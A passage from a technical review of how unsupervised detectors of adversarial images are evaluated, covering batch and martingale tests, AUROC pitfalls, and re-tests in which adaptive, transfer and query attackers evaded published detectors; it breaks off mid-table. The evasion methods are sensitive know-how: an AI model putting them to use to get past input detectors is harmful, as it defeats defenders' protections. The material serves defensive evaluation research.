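A batch test doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial, and its false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole. USAD can't run on a single input because there is no spread to measure. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the inputs in a flagged batch by their contribution to the statistic, but the ranking has no guarantee, so they suggest passing the batch to a detector that scores inputs individually.

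The defender must also wait for a batch to fill, or release the classifier's first outputs before the test has run. Either option is acceptable for deciding whether to slow down or investigate an account, but not for deciding whether a car should act on the road sign ahead. Video is a partial exception because one clip supplies many frames. On 40-frame clips, Zhou and colleagues detected 81.5% of attacked videos with no false alarms, though the sample had only 65 videos.

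### Sequential tests

A sequential test updates its evidence after every input, so the defender doesn't have to choose a batch size. The usual tool is an exchangeability martingale, which tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets that p-values will be small. The wealth starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the inputs are exchangeable. One possible factor is 1/(2√p), which is 5 when p = 0.01 and 0.5 when p = 1.

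In a fair game, wealth that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, a guide to the Python library MAPIE, therefore sets the alarm to go off when the wealth exceeds 1 divided by the chosen false-alarm level. Three inputs in a row with p = 0.01 would take the wealth from 1 to 125 and trigger an alarm at the 1% level. P-values computed from one fixed calibration set aren't independent, so the test keeps the guarantee exact by ranking each input against all earlier inputs as well as the calibration set.

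With this simple bet, each clean input typically multiplies the wealth by 0.82. After 20 clean inputs the wealth is about 0.02, and it would then take six inputs in a row with p = 0.01 to trigger the alarm. A martingale, like a batch test, is better at detecting a campaign of attacks than a single attack.

Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, apply the idea to sequences of images and report detecting FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples. Boström (2025), in *Testing Exchangeability for Multiple Sequences of P-values*, points out that running several tests at once raises the risk of a false alarm, which affects a defender with several cameras. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the allowed risk among the tests, so to keep the overall risk at 1% with ten cameras, each test would need a wealth of 1,000 to raise an alarm.

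An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the cause may not be an attack. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) notes that these martingales can react to a new mix of classes or to a change in what a class looks like. For a traffic-sign system, a car moving from a city onto a motorway could trigger an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) argues that a monitor should ideally adapt to mild shifts, raise the alarm quickly for harmful ones, and help identify the cause.

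### What the lack of labels costs

Clean data can set the FPR, but a detector also trained on attacks usually catches more of them at the same FPR. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) measured this difference in *SpaNN* by training the same detector with and without attacks. SpaNN detects adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns placed in a scene by an attacker. For each of 20 thresholds, it marks the neurons in an early layer whose activations exceed the threshold, then groups neighbouring marked neurons into clusters. A small network then detects attacks from how the clusters change between thresholds.

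The supervised version trained on clean images and images with a patch. The one-class version trained on clean images and random numbers labelled as attacks, so it never saw a real one. These are their accuracies on images with one patch and the same images without it:

| Dataset | Supervised | One-class |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA (people) | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 95.7% | 84.2% |
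| ImageNet | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 97.2% |

On Pascal VOC, the one-class version made nearly four times as many errors as the supervised one. INRIA was an exception when SpaNN used 50 thresholds, with the one-class version scoring 98.6% and the supervised one 96.5%. That difference is 12 images out of 576, so it may not mean much.

The supervised version, whose labels came from one patch, also did well on a more natural-looking patch that it hadn't seen. Its accuracy was between 90% and 92% on INRIA and about 85% on Pascal VOC, compared with 87.5% and 71.7% for the one-class version.

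The comparison probably understates the loss in detection performance. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report the best accuracy each version achieved, so they appear to have chosen the alarm threshold after seeing the results. A defender without labelled attacks has to accept whatever true-positive rate the clean-data threshold gives.

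## Measuring AUROC

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows how a detector's TPR and FPR rise together as its threshold falls, and the area under it summarises the curve in one number.

### Building the curve from nine scores

Suppose a test has five clean inputs with anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and four malicious inputs with scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. As the threshold falls, the detector flags more of both:

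| Flag scores at or above | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting TPR against FPR gives a staircase. Each clean input adds a column one-fifth wide under it, and the column's height is the share of malicious inputs that score above that clean input. The heights are 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the total area, which is the AUROC, is 4/5, or 0.80.

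Counting pairs gives the same answer. Five clean and four malicious inputs make 20 pairs, and the malicious input has the higher score in 16 of them, which is a fraction of 0.8. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* why the two calculations agree, whatever the distribution of the scores. In their example, a reader rated brain scans of 58 healthy and 51 diseased patients from 1 to 5. The diseased patient had the higher rating in 89.3% of the pairs, with ties counting half, and the area under the curve was also 0.893.

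AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all nine scores would not change it. It is also a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. In this example, an owner who can't accept any false alarms has to set the threshold above 0.8, and then catches only one attack in four.

### How the choice of inputs changes the result

The same detector can get very different AUROC values depending on which inputs go into the test. These are some changes to the example:

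| Change to the test | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Leave out the clean input scoring 0.8 | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| Add two unusual clean inputs, scoring 0.85 and 0.95 | 17 of 28 | 0.61 |
| Add harmless noise that raises every clean score by 0.25 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 |
| Leave out a failed attack scoring 0.4 | 13 of 15 | 0.87 |
| Leave out a failed attack scoring 0.9 | 11 of 15 | 0.73 |
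| Use a stronger attack that raises every malicious score by 0.15 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Use a weaker attack that lowers every malicious score by 0.15 | 13 of 20 | 0.65 |

The clean input scoring 0.8 might be a picture that the classifier gets wrong. A test that keeps only correctly classified clean images would drop it, but a deployed detector would still have to score it. Unusual clean inputs, such as snow-covered signs, belong in the test if the system will receive them in use. Noise-matched inputs like NoiSec's are a narrower test of whether the detector responds to the attack or only to the amount of noise. The noise usually makes the test harder, but it can help a detector that gives noisy images low scores.

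Counting only successful attacks can raise or lower AUROC. It raises AUROC when failed attacks look much like clean inputs. Suppose 70% of triggered images fool the model and have an AUROC of 0.95, while the rest are indistinguishable from clean images and have an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC over all of them is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82. Guo and colleagues saw a similar gap when they tested SCALE-UP on a weakly trained backdoor. Leaving out failed attacks can lower AUROC when the score is based on how easily the prediction changes. An attack that narrowly fails leaves the image close to a class boundary, where the prediction is unstable, so it can score higher than a successful attack.

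An average over attacks can hide complete failures. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an average AUROC of 0.758 over six triggers, but it did no better than guessing on two of them. Its average over the three patch triggers alone was 0.967.

### 2DSig-Detect and the zero-perturbation check

*2DSig-Detect* (Xie, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector whose evaluation illustrates several of these choices. The detector takes the activations of an early layer of an image classifier, arranged as 16 small grids, or channels, and summarises each channel with a "2D-signature", a short list of numbers describing how the values change across the grid.

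One of these numbers is the sum of the values at two opposite corners of the channel, minus the values at the other two. Another is found by multiplying the change from each position to its neighbour in one direction by the change in the other direction, then adding up the products. If a value of 0.5 has neighbours of 0.6 and 0.7 in those two directions, its product is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A further level of the signature combines such quantities again.

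The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance between an image's signature and the average signature of clean images. Each of CIFAR-10's ten classes has its own clean set and threshold, and the detector flags an image only if its scores exceed all ten thresholds. Xie and colleagues also tried the distance to the closest clean example, which gave similar AUROC values but took more than 100 times as long.

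Stronger attacks were easier to detect. For untargeted attacks on one of the classifiers using IFGSM, an iterated version of FGSM much like BIM, the TPR was 94% at ε = 0.03 and 83% at ε = 0.02. The FPR isn't stated, but judging from the F1 scores, it was about 25% if the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The TPR would presumably be much lower at an FPR of 1%.

The detector was fitted only on clean images, but Xie and colleagues used attacked images to choose the layer. They compared clean and attacked images at several layers and chose the one where the attack stood out most. The attack they used for this comparison, IFGSM at ε = 0.03, is also one of the attacks in the main results. They reasonably explain the choice by saying that early layers respond to fine detail before the network sorts images into classes, but a defender with no examples of attacks could not have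 made the comparison.

Choosing the best of several settings raises the reported AUROC even when none of them works. With 100 clean and 100 malicious inputs, a score that can't tell them apart typically has an AUROC within about 0.04 of 0.5. The best of four such independent scores has an average AUROC of about 0.54, and the best of 20 averages about 0.58. The gain disappears on new data. A fair test would choose the settings on clean data, or on attacks that don't appear in the final evaluation.

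Xie and colleagues also ran a simple check that every evaluation could include. They measured AUROC with ε set to zero, so the "attacked" images were clean. AUROC should then be about 0.5, because there is nothing to detect. For the untargeted set, it was 0.50 with the first level of the signature and 0.51 with the second.

For the targeted set, the AUROC values were 0.45 and 0.47. Xie and colleagues treat these as random guessing too, but averages this far below 0.5 over many images may have another cause. Each targeted set draws its images from the nine classes other than the target, so the two groups may have contained slightly different images.

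A zero-perturbation AUROC well above 0.5 would be more worrying. Suppose the test program saves attacked images in one file format and reads clean images from another. A detector could tell the groups apart by their compression marks and get an AUROC of 0.90 without detecting any attacks. Running unperturbed images through the same program would expose the problem, because the AUROC would stay well above 0.5.

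*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses a related check for detectors that monitor reinforcement-learning agents over time. It takes runs with no disturbance, labels the later part of each as if a disturbance had begun, and computes AUROC. A high value means the detector's scores drift upwards even without a disturbance, so part of its apparent success comes from timing. The benchmark therefore also compares disturbed and undisturbed runs at the same time step.

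### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that malicious inputs usually score lower than clean ones. A value of 0.47 from a small test may be due to chance. A value of 0.05 means either that the sign of the score was reversed or that the detector scores the attack as more normal than clean data. Reversing the sign is an easy mistake because some papers use high scores for clean inputs.

In *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022) tested a Mahalanobis detector on the features of backdoored networks. Its AUROC was 0.975 on each of two CIFAR-10 triggers but 0.048 on invisible triggers in a subset of ImageNet, where a clean image scored higher than a triggered one in about 95% of pairs.

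Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.048 to 0.952, so the score does separate triggered inputs from clean ones. But knowing to reverse it requires labelled attacks, and a detector that uses them is no longer unsupervised. The reversed detector would also have an AUROC of only 0.025 on the two CIFAR-10 triggers. Researchers who chose the better direction for each trigger could report at least 0.95 on all three, although no single direction achieves that. A defender who expects deviations in both directions can use a two-sided test, provided they choose it before seeing the attacks.

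Tied scores can also produce misleading results. For a score called GEM on traffic signs with WaNet triggers, Fu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.50 and a TPR of 100% at a nominal FPR of 5%. These can't both come from one ROC curve, because catching every attack at an FPR of 5% would make the AUROC at least 0.95. Nearly all the inputs probably had the same score, so a rule that flags everything at or above the threshold would flag the clean images along with the triggered ones. Averaged over all their backdoor tests, GEM appears to beat their own detector on TPR at this nominal FPR, by 91.6% to 89.4%, but GEM's AUROC is only 0.58, compared with 0.97 for their detector.

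### Sampling error

A different sample of inputs would give a somewhat different AUROC. For an AUROC of A measured on m malicious and n clean inputs, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn}

Q₁ is the probability that two random malicious inputs both score higher than one random clean input. Q₂ is the probability that one random malicious input scores higher than both of two random clean inputs. Both can be estimated from the scores, or approximated from the AUROC, A, as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

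For A = 0.90 with 100 inputs in each group, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The standard error is √(5.12/10,000), or about 0.023, so a rough 95% interval is 0.86 to 0.94. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the standard error falls to 0.007. With 10,000 clean inputs but still only 100 attacks, it falls only to 0.021.

NoiSec's AUROC values for BIM and PGD on medical images differ by 0.15. With 100 inputs in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03 if the tests were independent, so the gap is about five standard errors. The small sample probably doesn't explain a gap this large. A difference in how the two attacks were configured is a more likely explanation.

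Comparing two detectors on the same inputs gives a more precise answer than comparing them on separate samples, because an unusually difficult sample lowers both results. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to take this correlation into account. With correlation r between the two AUROC values, the standard error of their difference is

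SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

If both standard errors are 0.023, the standard error of the difference is 0.032 when r = 0 and 0.018 when r = 0.7. A difference of 0.04 could easily be chance in the first case but probably isn't in the second.

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. Ten attacked versions of one photograph, or a photograph and its slightly noisy copy, give less information than the same number of separate photographs. The formula also accounts only for variation from the choice of test inputs. Retraining the classifier or planting the backdoor again can also change the result, and measuring that variation requires repeating the experiment.

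### The same AUROC, very different detectors

The three invented detectors below all have an AUROC of 0.90:

- Detector A gives 80% of attacks a higher score than any clean input, and scores the other 20% just like clean inputs.
- Detector B's scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for clean inputs and one for attacks.
- Detector C gives 10% of clean inputs a higher score than any attack, and the other 90% a lower score than any attack.

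| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| TPR at 20% FPR | 84% | 83% | 100% |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 75% | 43% | 10% |

A's ROC curve starts at a TPR of 80% and rises slowly. C's TPR stays at 0% until the FPR reaches 10%, then jumps to 100%. If an owner can tolerate only 1% false alarms, A is the better choice, because C detects no attacks at that rate. C is better for an owner who has to catch nearly every attack and is able to check one clean input in ten by hand.

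*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case like detector C in a related field. Membership inference means trying to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A standard method was 60% accurate when half the examples were members, but it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. More than half of its AUROC came from FPRs above 50%. Carlini and colleagues argue that AUROC is therefore the wrong summary for security work.

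### Measures for particular purposes

TPR at a fixed FPR is the most useful measure when false alarms limit what the owner can deploy. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting TPR at very low FPRs, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting ROC curves with a logarithmic FPR axis, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as 10% to 100%. The clean test set must be large enough for the chosen FPR, because with 100 clean images, an FPR of 1% is a single image, and the measured TPR depends heavily on that image's score.

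FPR at 95% TPR suits an owner who must catch almost every attack and wants to know what share of clean inputs will be flagged as a result. However, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that papers disagree about which group counts as positive. If clean inputs are the positives, "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of attacks that get through when the detector accepts 95% of clean inputs. This changes detector A's result from 75% to 19% and detector C's from 10% to 100%, so the two definitions rank the detectors in opposite orders.

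Partial area averages the TPR over a chosen range of FPRs. For FPRs from 0 to 5%, the average is about 80% for A, 41% for B and zero for C. *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, uses partial area and TPR at a low FPR as its main measures, and reports full AUROC only as a supplement. Partial area is steadier than the TPR at a single FPR, but readers need to know the range and whether the authors rescaled the result, because without rescaling even a perfect detector gets only 0.05 over the 0 to 5% range.

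AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR (also called recall). It suits an owner who cares what share of alarms are real and knows roughly how common attacks are. Precision depends on the base rate, so the share of attacks in the test has to match the share in use. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of about 0.5 in a balanced test, but it would have about 0.17 in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which used one anomaly for every five normal examples.

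The rarity of attacks is a poor reason on its own to prefer AUPR to AUROC, though many researchers recommend AUPR whenever attacks are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that AUPR isn't generally better for comparing models on imbalanced data, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. AUPR could therefore rise when a detector improves on the image classes attacked most in the test, but barely change when it improves on other classes. AUPR is still informative about performance on a particular workload.

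None of these measures reflects how far apart the two groups of scores are. The AUROC is 1 if every clean input scores below 0.2 and every attack above 0.8. It is also 1 if the two groups nearly touch at 0.5, although a slight drift in clean scores would then cause errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the FPR and the share of missed attacks separately over all thresholds from 0 to 1, then takes the mean of the two. An AUTC of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 means no separation. However, AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1, and squaring or otherwise rescaling them changes the result, so it can't fairly compare detectors whose scores have different scales.

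They also warn against choosing a new threshold for each test set, since a deployed detector has only one. They tested ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with one threshold that gave an FPR of 5%:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Share missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% |

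The average AUROC of 0.956 does not reflect the detector's failure to catch half of the SVHN house-number images. Choosing the SVHN threshold using those images lowers the share missed to 18.5%, but raises the FPR to 18.5% as well.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a published AUROC, and compare it with others, if the report gives:

- the number and source of the clean test inputs, including any added noise, any unusual inputs and any that the authors left out
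- the attack's settings, including ε and its distance measure, the number of steps and the success rate without a detector
- whether failed attacks count as positives
- a separate AUROC for each attack, with its standard error
- the AUROC at zero perturbation, with the images going through the same processing
- the direction of the score, how the calculation treats ties, and when the authors fixed both
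- the data used to choose the layer, the noise level and every other setting
- the TPR at an FPR the owner could accept, using one threshold for all attacks, set on separate clean data, and the FPR that this threshold actually produced
- which group counts as positive, and the share of attacks in the test, beside any precision-recall area
- the individual scores, from which anyone can compute the other measures

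## How results change with what the attacker knows

A threshold set on clean inputs fixes the false-positive rate (FPR) in advance, so an attacker who learns about the detector can change only the true-positive rate. Comparing FPRs across attackers therefore has to mean comparing the FPR a defender would have to accept to catch a given share of each attacker's inputs.

Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector produces images with a mean score of 3. An adaptive attacker lowers the mean to 1, with the same spread.

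| Measure | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 75% | 9% |
| FPR needed for 95% TPR | 9% | 74% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |

An AUROC of 0.76 may sound tolerable, but at a 1% FPR this detector misses ten adaptive attacks for every one it catches.

The FPR is fixed only for inputs that the attacker leaves alone. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who alters texts so that a detector flags them while the classifier still labels them correctly. Depending on the test, 40% to 80% of these texts set off the detector FGWS, 12% to 69% set off WDR, and 19% to 52% set off UAPAD. The paper counts these alarms as false positives, but Shahriar and colleagues, who want to flag failed attacks too, would presumably count them as correct. Either way, an operator who keeps getting alarms about correct answers may stop trusting the detector.

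### The 2017 re-tests

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors in 2017 and evaded all of them. Three of these score single images and need no labelled attacks: the PCA score, and the kernel density and dropout scores of Feinman and colleagues. In the table, the unaware attacker is the zero-knowledge attacker described earlier, and the fully informed attacker is the perfect-knowledge one. Both used versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Distortion is the average Euclidean distance from the original image.

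| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker | Distortion, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, MNIST | detected | evades | not reported |
| PCA, CIFAR-10 | not detected | – | – |
| Kernel density, MNIST | detected | evades | 2.05 and 3.81 |
| Kernel density, CIFAR-10 | not detected | – | – |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% detected | 98% succeed | 2.05 and 3.68 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | 98% succeed | about 0.2 and 1.1 |

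The PCA score's success on MNIST came from the black borders described earlier. For dropout on MNIST, the threshold caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images at an FPR below 1%. The paper gives no FPR for the other rows, although it recommends reporting the TPR at a 1% FPR.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher kernel density than its original in 80% of cases, so the detector would have rated it as more normal. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite when they ran BIM well past the class boundary. The two teams used different networks, but the difference in attacks probably matters more. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that worked, and an image altered that way doesn't have to end up in a sparse region.

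On MNIST, evading a detector required changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, evading the dropout detector required about five times as much distortion, but the result still looked like the original. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

Hiding the exact detector from the attacker helped little. An attacker with 5% of the MNIST training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded against the kernel density detector with no extra distortion. Adversarial images built on a substitute model worked against the dropout detector 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion.

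The dropout test also shows how easily an evaluation can overstate a detector's robustness, even against an adaptive attacker, if it stops after the first attempt. The detector still caught 60% of the images in the fully informed attacker's first attempt. Carlini and Wagner worked out why that attack had failed and changed it. The revised attack reached the 98% in the table, although the attacker had the same knowledge both times.

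A batch test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) failed even when the attacker was unaware of the detector. It did not detect a set of 100 adversarial MNIST images, or even a set of 10,000 from CIFAR-10. Newer batch tests do better, including USAD against the adaptive PGD attack used to evaluate it.

### Re-tests of detectors that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 most new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. With full access to each model and its defence, they got past all thirteen, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

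One of the thirteen was the noise test of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, which measures how noise changes the gaps between class scores. They had reported detecting 71.4% of CIFAR-10 attacks with ε = 8/255. The first new attack reduced this to 17%, or 10% for a version with ten sources of noise, which needs more computation. The final attack fooled the classifier every time and was never detected, so the detector flagged a smaller share of attacks than of clean images.

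Tramèr and colleagues explain that the noise test was detecting side effects of standard attacks. Some attacks stop just across a class boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction, while others push the classifier to unusually high confidence. An attacker who knows about the test can produce images with ordinary confidence and stability under noise.

A two-sided test has the same weakness. A detector that Hu and colleagues published in 2019 flags an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. In the re-test, the attacker found images that passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacks. Flagging both extremes still helps catch different kinds of attackers who are unaware of the detector, but an adaptive attacker can search for images that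 fall between the extremes.

A third defence, by Li and colleagues, combines a classifier that involves random sampling with a check for unusual class probabilities. In a re-test on CIFAR-10, attacks that ignored the check set it off only 10% of the time, and an attack that took it into account succeeded every time. The re-test found a simpler problem on MNIST, where the classifier was so variable that it misclassified unaltered images with a probability of 5% to 10%, so anyone who kept resubmitting the same image would eventually get a wrong answer.

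A defence by Yin and colleagues lost less accuracy under attack. At a 5% false positive rate, one version fell from the reported 30% to 11%, and another from 55% to 37%. But its detectors had trained on adversarial examples, so this result is weak evidence of what a defender can achieve with clean data alone.

### Success rate at a fixed false-positive rate

An attack must both fool the classifier and evade the detector to succeed. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) therefore report a "success rate at 5%", the share of all attempts that produce the attacker's chosen label and pass the detector when its threshold is set for a 5% FPR.

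In the invented example above, the detector passes 9% of the unaware attacker's images and 74% of the adaptive attacker's at that threshold. If each attacker's images fool the classifier 90% of the time, regardless of the detector's score, the attackers' success rates at 5% are about 8% and 67%.

Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The Honeypot defence plants its own hidden patterns in the classifier, so that attacks drift towards them and leave recognisable activations. Dense Layer Analysis looks for attacks in the activations of later layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image. The steganalysis detector uses statistics of neighbouring pixels. The attacker had each classifier and detector in full. The table gives the better result of up to two attacks:

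| Detector | Attack success in earlier tests | Re-test, 5% FPR, ε = 0.01 | Re-test, 50% FPR, ε = 0.01 | Re-test, 5% FPR, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% |

A detector that flagged inputs at random would miss 95% of attacks at a 5% FPR and 50% at a 50% FPR. At the larger attack budget, every detector in the table did worse than random flagging. At the smaller budget, the steganalysis detector did about as well as random flagging at a 50% FPR.

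Dense Layer Analysis and the steganalysis detector each failed against an attacker who knew about it, even though both were trained on labelled attacks, which should have been an advantage. These results apply only indirectly to unsupervised detectors.

### Transfer attackers and query attackers

There are two kinds of black-box attackers. A transfer attacker builds an image using a substitute model, then submits the finished image to the real service. A query attacker sends the real service a long series of slightly different images and uses each answer to choose the next one.

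Transfer and query attackers may also know about the detector, although the black-box attackers in NoiSec's tests did not take it into account. A transfer attacker who knows which detector is in place can train a substitute for it too, as the attackers with partial knowledge did in the 2017 re-tests. If the service rejects flagged inputs, a query attacker can also learn a little about the detector's threshold from each rejection.

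Query attacks do leave evidence that a single image doesn't contain. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the search itself:

1. The service stores each user's recent queries as short lists of numbers, which a neural network computes so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists.
2. For each new query, the detector finds the k most similar stored queries and averages their distances from it.
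3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the service can close the account.

This detector treats a small distance as suspicious, unlike most detectors in this field, which look for large ones. It needs no labelled attacks. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. They measure success by how many accounts an attacker has to open, assuming that each account costs something.

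The 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to each query. If false alarms were independent, an honest user who sent 1,000 unrelated photographs would have a 63% chance of at least one, so closing accounts at the first flag would be harsh. Many honest users also send related photographs. A security camera, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical frames, and calibrating the threshold on unrelated photographs doesn't show how often those frames will raise a false alarm.

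Chen and colleagues' detector still worked when they tested it against attackers who disguised their queries. Later detectors of this kind, including Blacklight and PIHA, also looked strong at first. Feng (2023) then tested them in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* against attackers who started with only query access, used their first queries to learn how the detector behaved, and adapted the rest accordingly. The attacks' success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

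A defender can respond by lowering the similarity required to flag queries, but this also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, make this trade-off explicit by deriving upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (June 2026) try to ease the trade-off with a two-stage detector. It first collects similar queries using a loose threshold, then checks how the classifier's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should follow a pattern over time. In their tests, the detector reached a TPR of 1.00 with an FPR of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and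 0.42 for an earlier detector. It also withstood the attack from Feng's paper.

An FPR of 6% is high for a service with few attackers, even if it is measured per sequence rather than per image. The method assumes that the probabilities for harmless video frames are independent over time. That seems doubtful for a car driving slowly towards a camera, so a builder should measure the FPR on real video.

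An attacker with many accounts can spread queries across them so that no single account looks suspicious. Blacklight avoids this by comparing each query with those from all users. Detectors that compare queries cannot catch a transfer attacker, who may submit only one image. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest pairing their detector with a separate defence against transferred attacks.

### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

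When an adaptive attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack was weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a way to tell these apart. They modify the classifier so that an undetected adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it:

1. For a clean image, choose a random point at the edge of the perturbation budget that the detector doesn't flag.
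2. Replace only the classifier's last layer, and train the new one to give this point a different label from the clean image and from many other points closer to it.
3. Run the attack from the original evaluation, and record whether it finds an undetected image with the wrong label.
4. Repeat for many images, and compare the attack's success rate with that of random guessing.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Performance far above random guessing shows that the task wasn't trivial.

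An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this regular test if the detector rarely flags anything near the clean image. If the detector flags only 2% of the wrongly labelled images that an attack might find, such an attack will pass about 98% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the detector flags the planted example and the attack has to find a wrongly labelled image that gets flagged. An attack that ignores the detector would pass this inverted test only about 2% of the time. An attack has to pass both tests to show that it can steer the detector's score.

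The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed. One of these was the evaluation of ML-LOO, a detector with a reported accuracy under attack of 99%. The attack used to get that figure ignored the detector, and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack scored 99% and reduced ML-LOO's accuracy to below 12%, with the detector set to a 5% false positive rate.

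Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because it ran a sound attack with the wrong labels. The attack Bryniarski and colleagues used to break the Honeypot defence didn't reach 95%, so a stronger one may exist.

Together, the re-tests suggest what a convincing evaluation should do:

- State what the attacker has: the classifier, the type of detector, its parameters, its threshold, any secret key, and its answers to queries.
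- Attack the detector's own score with a strong iterative method. FGSM alone isn't enough. Carlini and Wagner re-tested a supervised detector that caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, and against their stronger attack it caught 81% at a 28% FPR.
- Report the attacker's success rate at an FPR the owner could accept, along with the distortion.
- Show that the attack passes the regular and inverted tests, and that it always succeeds when the budget is unlimited.

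Tramèr and colleagues add that nobody can fully automate this work. AutoAttack doesn't apply directly to many detectors, and a new design usually needs an attack made for it. They also recommend keeping attacks simple, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) is a good model for reporting results. It gives the attack success rate at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, with every threshold set on the same benign files. Its detectors learned from labelled malware, but the format would suit an unsupervised detector equally well.

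### Recent detectors under direct attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far, in November 2026, attacked three common unsupervised scores directly. One is the classifier's highest class probability, with low values suspicious. Another, called energy, summarises the raw scores of all classes. The third is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. They compared these with their own verifier, a second network trained on attacks. The table gives the TPR at a 5% FPR, counting only images that fooled the classifier:

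| Score and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
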